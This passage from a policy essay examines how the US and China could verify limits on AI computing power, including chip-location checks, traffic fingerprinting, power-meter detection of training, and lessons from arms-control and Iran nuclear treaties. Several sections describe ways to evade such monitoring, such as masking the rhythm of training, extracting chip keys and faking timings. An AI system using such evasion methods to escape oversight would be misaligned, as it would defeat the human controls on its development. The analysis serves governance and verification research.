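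Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But Nvidia was reviewing one of its largest customers. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after admitting to affairs, including one with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the accusation. The US government had announced no charges against Megaspeed when it confirmed a criminal investigation of the company.

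Trump defended the Commerce Department's delay in naming Megaspeed as a security threat, saying that earlier action could have caused "a blow-up with China" (ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). Under the earlier test of when cheating is worthwhile, this delay makes the loss from being caught small, and better records would not increase it. But the government has charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

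### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent must come from a chip no more than 400 kilometres away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip over fibre between a server in Singapore and a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even through empty space, it would take 17. A smuggler could delay a chip's reply to make it look farther away, but couldn't make a chip in Shenzhen reply within four milliseconds.

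The method has other weak points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted a chip's key could use it in another device to respond from the approved address. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who controlled the trusted server could fake the timings. Chips in crates and warehouses can't respond, and a chip that stops responding may be broken or stolen. Inspectors would still need a register to know which chips should be responding.

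Cost isn't a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called compulsory chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

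Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text provides only for "periodic" inspections, which would let an owner prepare for them.

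On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law by 6 December.

Chinese officials see such features as possible backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a machine. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors.

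The objection has technical merit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it may be extremely difficult to prove that a new feature inside a chip has no hidden purpose. Companies guard their designs closely, and any technique that could examine a finished chip completely would destroy it. A location check needs only a signed reply from the chip, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, or that a later software update won't add other functions. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with a Huawei chip said to report its location.

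### Checking the work without reading it

Even a perfect register of chips would not show what they are doing, and no government would let foreign inspectors find out by reading its companies' models, methods and customer messages. The proposed solution is to record the chips' work in a form that inspectors can't read and test small parts of it later.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cables that carry data in and out of a data centre. The device would record the time of each batch of traffic and turn the batch into a hash, a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but changing the data even slightly produces a different one. Inspectors would later pick a hash at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data and show which declared task it came from. The company couldn't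 invent a harmless task afterwards, because the invented data would have the wrong hash.

Someone then has to repeat the task to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together. An agreed program would rerun the task on the company's data, and the inspectors would receive only a result such as "matches" or "does not match". If 1% of the records were false, rerunning 300 random tasks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for the register.

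Calculations are hard to repeat exactly because chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This sometimes changes the next word a model writes. *DiFR* (2025) describes two ways to check a model despite these differences. One reruns the model with the same random choices and compares the words it produces, which reliably reveals a wrong setup after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The other compares numbers from inside the model and can detect a subtle change from a single token, but the company has to record those numbers while the model runs.

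Recomputation can show that the declared work was real, but it can't rule out undeclared work. Inspectors therefore also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If a company with 100,000 H100s accounted for only 90% of their time, the rest would equal 10,000 chips working full-time, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. An honest company with idle chips would therefore have to prove that they were idle.

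A power meter could help detect whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes two readings a second. If the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

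They then tried eight ways of hiding it. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm disappeared. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's readings still revealed at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A cheat with a fixed number of chips would therefore need roughly two to four times as long, giving inspectors more chances to notice.

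Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, inspectors watching 100 compliant data centres would get a false alarm about every ten days, so they would need a way to look more closely without accusing anyone. The results also come from simulated data centres. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to measurements of the current supplied to real Nvidia H200 chips, including some that were secretly used for training while supposedly answering users.

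A blunter method would make forbidden training impractical instead of detecting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody added more. The limit would become less useful if engineers found ways to train with less communication.

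All these devices are worthless if the owner can open them unnoticed. Tamper-evident equipment only has to reveal a break-in, not prevent it. Cameras and seals can do part of this. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared task and control which other chips it exchanges data with.

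Separate devices are also easier for rivals to trust than new features inside an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that a network recorder doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could produce it together in an older factory. Each could take apart a random sample of the finished devices and install the rest.

### What exists and what is still to come

| Method | State of development | Time its proponents expect |
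|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Available | Can begin at once, given access |
| Location by signal delay | Prototype on H100 chips | About a year |
| Recording network traffic | Designs and early tests | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| Power and other sensors | Simulations and small experiments | One to three years |
| Secure processor in a sealed enclosure | Design | Under two years, then fitting to existing chips |
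| New security features inside chips | Some older features already in use | Several years |

The shortest estimate comes from Harack and colleagues, who also say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network recorders on a large scale. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The one-to-three-year and two-year figures date from November 2024 and cover only the work required, not the wait for funding. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they list unsolved problems for each technical method, such as how to detect a program written to look honest when inspectors rerun only part of it.

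Some of that work has begun. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by the engineering company Amodo. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network recorders with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

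Both projects use Nvidia chips. An agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's Ascend chips, which round numbers and draw power differently. Engineers would need to repeat much of the testing on those chips, preferably with Chinese colleagues who could test the checks by trying to cheat.

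## Treaty limits on missiles and proposed limits on computing power

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit only weapons that each could count without entering the other's territory, so they limited missile launchers. Several proposals for AI would limit computing power for much the same reason, and the missile agreements give some idea of how well such limits work.

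### Silos that satellites could count

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, let each country defend two areas against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area.

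| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |

The United States accepted lower numbers partly because it had more long-range bombers, which the agreement didn't cover, and better missiles.

Satellites can photograph submarines in the shipyard and missile silos, which take many months to dig and can't be moved. But a missile fits inside a shed, and satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads it carried. The Soviet delegation never supplied figures for its own forces and used American figures instead. The journalist John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

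In both agreements, each government also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (its satellites and other remote sensors) and not to deliberately conceal anything in ways that impeded verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. A joint commission dealt with complaints in private. For example, Soviet officials objected to the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during upgrades, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

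### More warheads under the same limit

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s, 550 of its 1,054 land-based missiles carried three warheads each, so the land-based force could attack 2,154 targets instead of 1,054. Of its 656 submarine missiles, 496 carried about ten warheads each, so the submarine force could attack roughly 5,100 targets instead of 656. Altogether, American missiles could attack more than four times as many targets as before, with no additional launchers.

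The Soviet Union first tested missiles with multiple, independently targeted warheads in 1973. The largest, the SS-18, could carry up to ten warheads, and the Soviets had 308 silos for it. American planners now worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy US silos. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully.

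The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles in 1970. The American proposal would have stopped tests and required on-site inspections. Only the United States had tested multiple warheads, so a test ban would have preserved its lead. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up, and the United States could not have checked the factories by satellite. Neither government accepted the other's proposal.

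Negotiators later found a partial solution. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, counted any missile of a type that had flown with multiple warheads as carrying them. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so neither had to look inside the other's missiles to apply the rule.

### A radar everyone could see and laboratories nobody could

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because radars deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

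The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American officials thought its design and position suited early warning, and President Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation. Three members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987 and judged that it was not yet a violation. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Soviet officials had apparently chosen the site because building farther north would have cost more.

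The satellite detected the radar years before it could operate, but the two governments argued over its purpose for six years, and construction continued for much of that time. The United States stayed in the treaty, although it said in 1988 that it would sign no new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. Governments could similarly argue over whether a large data centre was training models.

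In the same year as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections. The United States had already given up such weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it.

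Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's admission. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In terms of the earlier test of when cheating is worthwhile, the Soviet leaders had seen a military gain and very little chance of getting caught.

### Inspectors who moved in

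The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) went much further than SALT I by banning a whole class of missile. A ban is easier to check than a limit because even one missile is a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching.

Each side could also inspect declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the site, and their hosts had to get them there within nine hours. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

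For missiles still allowed under the treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for 12 hours. Satellites could then photograph what was inside without any foreigner entering the base.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. Without inspectors, the two governments were again arguing over intelligence that neither wanted to publish.

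### A draft treaty for computing power

Most proposals to limit AI by restricting computing power would cap the number of operations in a training run, though the proposed caps vary widely. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, proposed banning training runs above 10²⁷ operations and systems that perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second when in use. The second limit was meant to stop anyone from getting around the first by running a permitted model on a huge number of chips.

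The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants a cap a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

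| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The proposed cap of 10²⁴ training operations was low even for 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limited the number of operations instead, and set the cap below the level at which they expected danger.

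A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit all its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. They could allow only techniques on an agreed list and could not take any data away. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could pause the training.

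Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the cap.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each has a veto. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days without their approval. The council would also approve inspections of suspected secret sites, so negotiators would need to make sure that neither government could veto an inspection of its own territory. Taiwan could open its chip factories to inspectors without signing the agreement, as it already does with its nuclear sites.

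Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to unspecified measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Sanctions would probably work against a small country, but if China or the United States broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other country would return to the AI race.

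The restrictions would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for this, including a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could reasonably disagree for a long time about whether these conditions had been met. Leaving the ABM Treaty was simpler, because either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002.

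A country that left the AI treaty could catch the other by surprise, because the draft leaves the chips in place. At the speeds assumed earlier, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap, in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime.

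US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). The bill would not bind China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up.

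### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Better algorithms make each calculation more useful, much as multiple warheads made each launcher more destructive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation AI needs to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to a third of the previous year's amount. A cap on computation meant to hold ability constant would have to fall at the same rate, and so would the limit on unmonitored chips.

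| Years after signing | Training cap needed (operations) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would need to monitor every H100, and eventually home computers. If the trend has continued since August 2025, a run of 10²⁴ operations today would produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3, which the cap would have excluded at the time. Better algorithms would have made each calculation about four times as valuable in 16 months. The United States took most of the 1970s to increase the value of each of its missiles by that much.

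The comparison is loose, since four times the effective computation does not make a model four times as capable. A cap on computing power would probably also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and some methods help much more in very large training runs than in small ones. But improvements can come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to the same estimate.

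Algorithms are also harder to observe than warheads. The Soviet Union had to flight-test multiple-warhead missiles before deploying them, and American sensors could follow those tests. It also had to fit new missiles into its silos one at a time. A new training method can spread to every data centre in a country within a day without any change visible from outside.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research as well. They admit that a research ban is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap would fail without one. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve.

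The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worrying precedent for this part of the plan. It employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, until one of them defected. Interviews would have helped only if the scientists could speak freely, and AI researchers in China or in a secret American programme might not be able to.

AI systems may also do more of the research themselves, which would leave fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, controls on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use finished models. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. If he is right, it is already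 too late to rely on a cap on training computation alone, at least in the form MIRI proposed.

### What Amodei and Altman want

Amodei's September essay proposed "pacing", or developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and democratic countries to agree on limits. Those countries' governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*.

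On 30 November both men published more detailed proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not build AI first and since he believes that companies can build it safely. He asks Congress for a law that would:

- require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
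- require independent testing, and let the government block unsafe models
- put outside evaluators inside the companies
- set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further

The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, Common Dreams reports. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. It is using the time partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

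In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first set should concern how well people can monitor a model.

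OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity and will publish its own progress on that measure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

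A limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would avoid the problem that multiple warheads posed for missile limits, because a better algorithm improves the score even when the amount of computation stays the same. But satellites can't measure perplexity. Inspectors would need access to the model and a set of texts it had never seen, and a government could cheat by showing them a weaker model. Further training can also make a model much better at writing software or attacking computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity might work well as a standard among companies that already accept outside evaluators, but rival governments would find it harder to verify than a count of chips.

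OpenAI's proposal would have governments do less than Amodei's would, and other developers do more. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that progress doesn't put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Altman had also backed a federal framework of safety rules in September.

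Some American critics think both companies ask for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that nothing he proposed would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably judge how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time would give risky ones official endorsement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

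### The governments' refusals

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying in Ireland that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today reports. But his administration has accepted some of the less restrictive ideas. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

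China's foreign ministry answered the September essay within days. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the ministry saw no reason for a pause and said China would continue the open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit. Faisal reports that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the United States of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

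Chinese experts gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back AI because of "one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals.

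Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should determine how fast AI advances, rather than powerful people with vested interests (The Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He wanted rules like those in civil aviation, where strict safety requirements coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

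Gong has a point about vested interests. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and rules written around their present practices could burden smaller competitors. But his aviation comparison supports Amodei's position more than the case for a fast pace. Regulators ground aircraft they consider unsafe, and a new airliner usually takes several years to certify. If AI companies needed similar approval before using each new model, they would move much more slowly than Amodei's 60 to 90 days would require.

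Gao's exception is also broader than it may sound, because an AI system that builds its own successor could well change its goals or exceed its design. The panellists agreed that the industry already faces recursive self-improvement. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* describes the remaining disagreement as one over whether to slow the whole industry or only dangerous systems.

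Dangerous systems are hard to recognise in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. MIRI gives the same reason for counting computing operations instead. A rule against goal-changing systems would be close to what both sides say they want, but nobody can yet check compliance before a system exists. A cap on computing power is easier to check, though it would also stop many harmless models.

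### Would a limit freeze the American lead?

Amodei's writing gives the Chinese suspicion some support. His September essay says coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He puts that lead at six to 12 months, according to Xataka. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants chip restrictions to continue. From Beijing, that can easily look like the American test ban on multiple warheads in 1970.

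Whether a limit would preserve the US lead depends on its design. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries would progress at the same speed without a limit.

| Limit on both countries | Effect on a six-month gap |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt | The gap in ability lasts as long as the halt |
| Ceiling that the United States reaches in a year | China reaches it six months later and the gap closes |
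| Half the normal speed | The gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 12 months to close it instead of six |

MIRI's cap is closest to an immediate halt, because it is far below the computing power already used to train the leading models. American companies would keep their better models, and China could not train new ones to match them. Yet Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. The United States could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train better models and extend its lead.

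A high cap would suit China better. If both countries accepted Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations, Huawei's data centre at Horinger would take about six months to reach it, and Colossus 2 would take two weeks. The American advantage in chips would then affect how soon each country reached the cap and how many copies of a model it could run afterwards. That would be a bad deal for a US president who wants to stay ahead, and a worse one for anyone who thinks models trained with 10²⁷ operations are already dangerous.

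The 1972 agreements suggest another way to deal with unequal positions. They set unequal limits, and each government accepted some of the other's advantages because it had different ones of its own. An AI agreement might let China catch up in certain civilian uses, or give both countries access to safety research, while limiting the development of systems that build their successors. But the Soviet Union had a large and growing missile force when it signed. China's AI industry is closer to America's in the quality of its models than in the number of its chips, so Chinese leaders may prefer to wait until they have more to trade.

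American opponents of a slowdown argue the reverse, that any limit binding only American companies would help China. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and four would use up a 12-month lead. The lead would shrink by at most that much, since companies could keep working in other ways while they waited. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. He would also like Amodei to say whether Amodei would want a pause if every country joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, but not his belief that companies can build AI safely.

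Since both governments expect to gain from further progress, neither is likely to accept a cap soon.

### What could stand without a cap

Some parts of a computing treaty would still be useful on their own. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urges officials to raise pacing in the official dialogue and suggests that a first result could be a way to define urgent safety concerns. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. MIRI's own plan begins with openness and confidence-building and leaves the caps until later.

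The exchange of data centre lists suggested earlier would be the simplest part. The Soviet Union first gave agreed figures for its long-range weapons in 1979, seven years after SALT I had limited them. With AI, the two governments could exchange figures before agreeing on any limit. If they later wanted a cap, they would already have several years' experience of checking the lists.

Along with the lists, the two governments could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Neither would dazzle the other's satellites with lasers, or put up roofs or screens solely to hide a declared data centre. As in 1972, companies could keep their normal building practices, so China could go on putting its electrical substations indoors.

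The 1972 promise protected satellites used to check a particular treaty. Without a cap on computing power, a new promise would have to refer to the declarations instead. The MIRI draft also counts cyber operations among national technical means, but neither China nor the United States would agree to leave foreign hackers alone in its data centres. A promise limited to satellites would be much easier for both to accept.

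Giving notice of large training runs is harder, but domestic rules offer a starting point. European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Washington and Beijing could tell each other in advance about runs above an agreed size, giving only the developer, the month and a broad range for the amount of computation.

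Unlike an unannounced missile launch, a secret training run might never be discovered, particularly if the company kept the model for its own use. Advance notices of training runs would therefore be reliable only if both governments found them useful and they did companies little harm. A company's rivals would certainly want to know when it was about to train its next model. Sending the notice only to officials and rounding the start date to the nearest quarter might limit the harm to the company, but would also give the other government less information.

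The United States and China could learn to measure training runs before they agree to limit them. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical caps. For years, American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Their estimates could be off by as much as a factor of two, and they accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later, with new rules for inspections. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial by measuring one harmless training run in each country with equipment that both sides had examined.

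## Export-control relief in return for agreed steps

Joint measurements and exchanged lists would require China to reveal more than it does now, and its negotiators keep asking for American chips in return. Under conditional relief, the United States would ease export controls in exchange for specified steps by China and restore them if China stopped taking those steps. The best-tested bargain of this kind is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China helped negotiate.

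### What Iran gave up and what it got

Iran reached the nuclear deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators turned the general aim of keeping Iran from building a bomb quickly into quantities that inspectors could measure.

| | Before | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) | About 19,000 | 6,104 |
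| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Highest enrichment (a bomb needs about 90%) | 20%, until January 2014 | 3.67% |
| Time to make enough material for one bomb | Two to three months | About a year |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, watched the enrichment sites continuously and could follow uranium from the mine onwards. Iran could delay inspectors' access to a suspected secret site by 24 days at most.

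Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It disconnected about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11,000 kg of enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor's core with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended or were suspended the same day. Restrictions on arms and missiles were to expire between 2020 and 2025.

Restoring UN sanctions on Iran would normally take a Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default. If a party to the deal told the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, which any permanent member could veto. Diplomats called this "snapback".

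### The American withdrawal of 2018

President Barack Obama made the deal without the Senate's approval. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". This was easy under American law because Congress had not repealed its sanctions and the president had to renew the waivers every 120 or 180 days.

Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. He kept signing the waivers for more than a year, then announced on 8 May 2018 that he was leaving the deal. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from twice slightly exceeding the heavy-water limit in 2016.

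Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to under 500,000 in 2019. Its government stayed within the limits for about a year before exceeding them. By June 2025 it had around 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

The inspections had worked, so better verification would not have saved the Iran nuclear deal. Iran could punish an American withdrawal only by enriching more uranium, which was slow and risked a war, and Trump evidently thought he could accept that.

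The United States could not take back all of the relief. Iran's national airline had ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus. Three arrived before the United States revoked the licences, and Iran kept them but never received the rest.

### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

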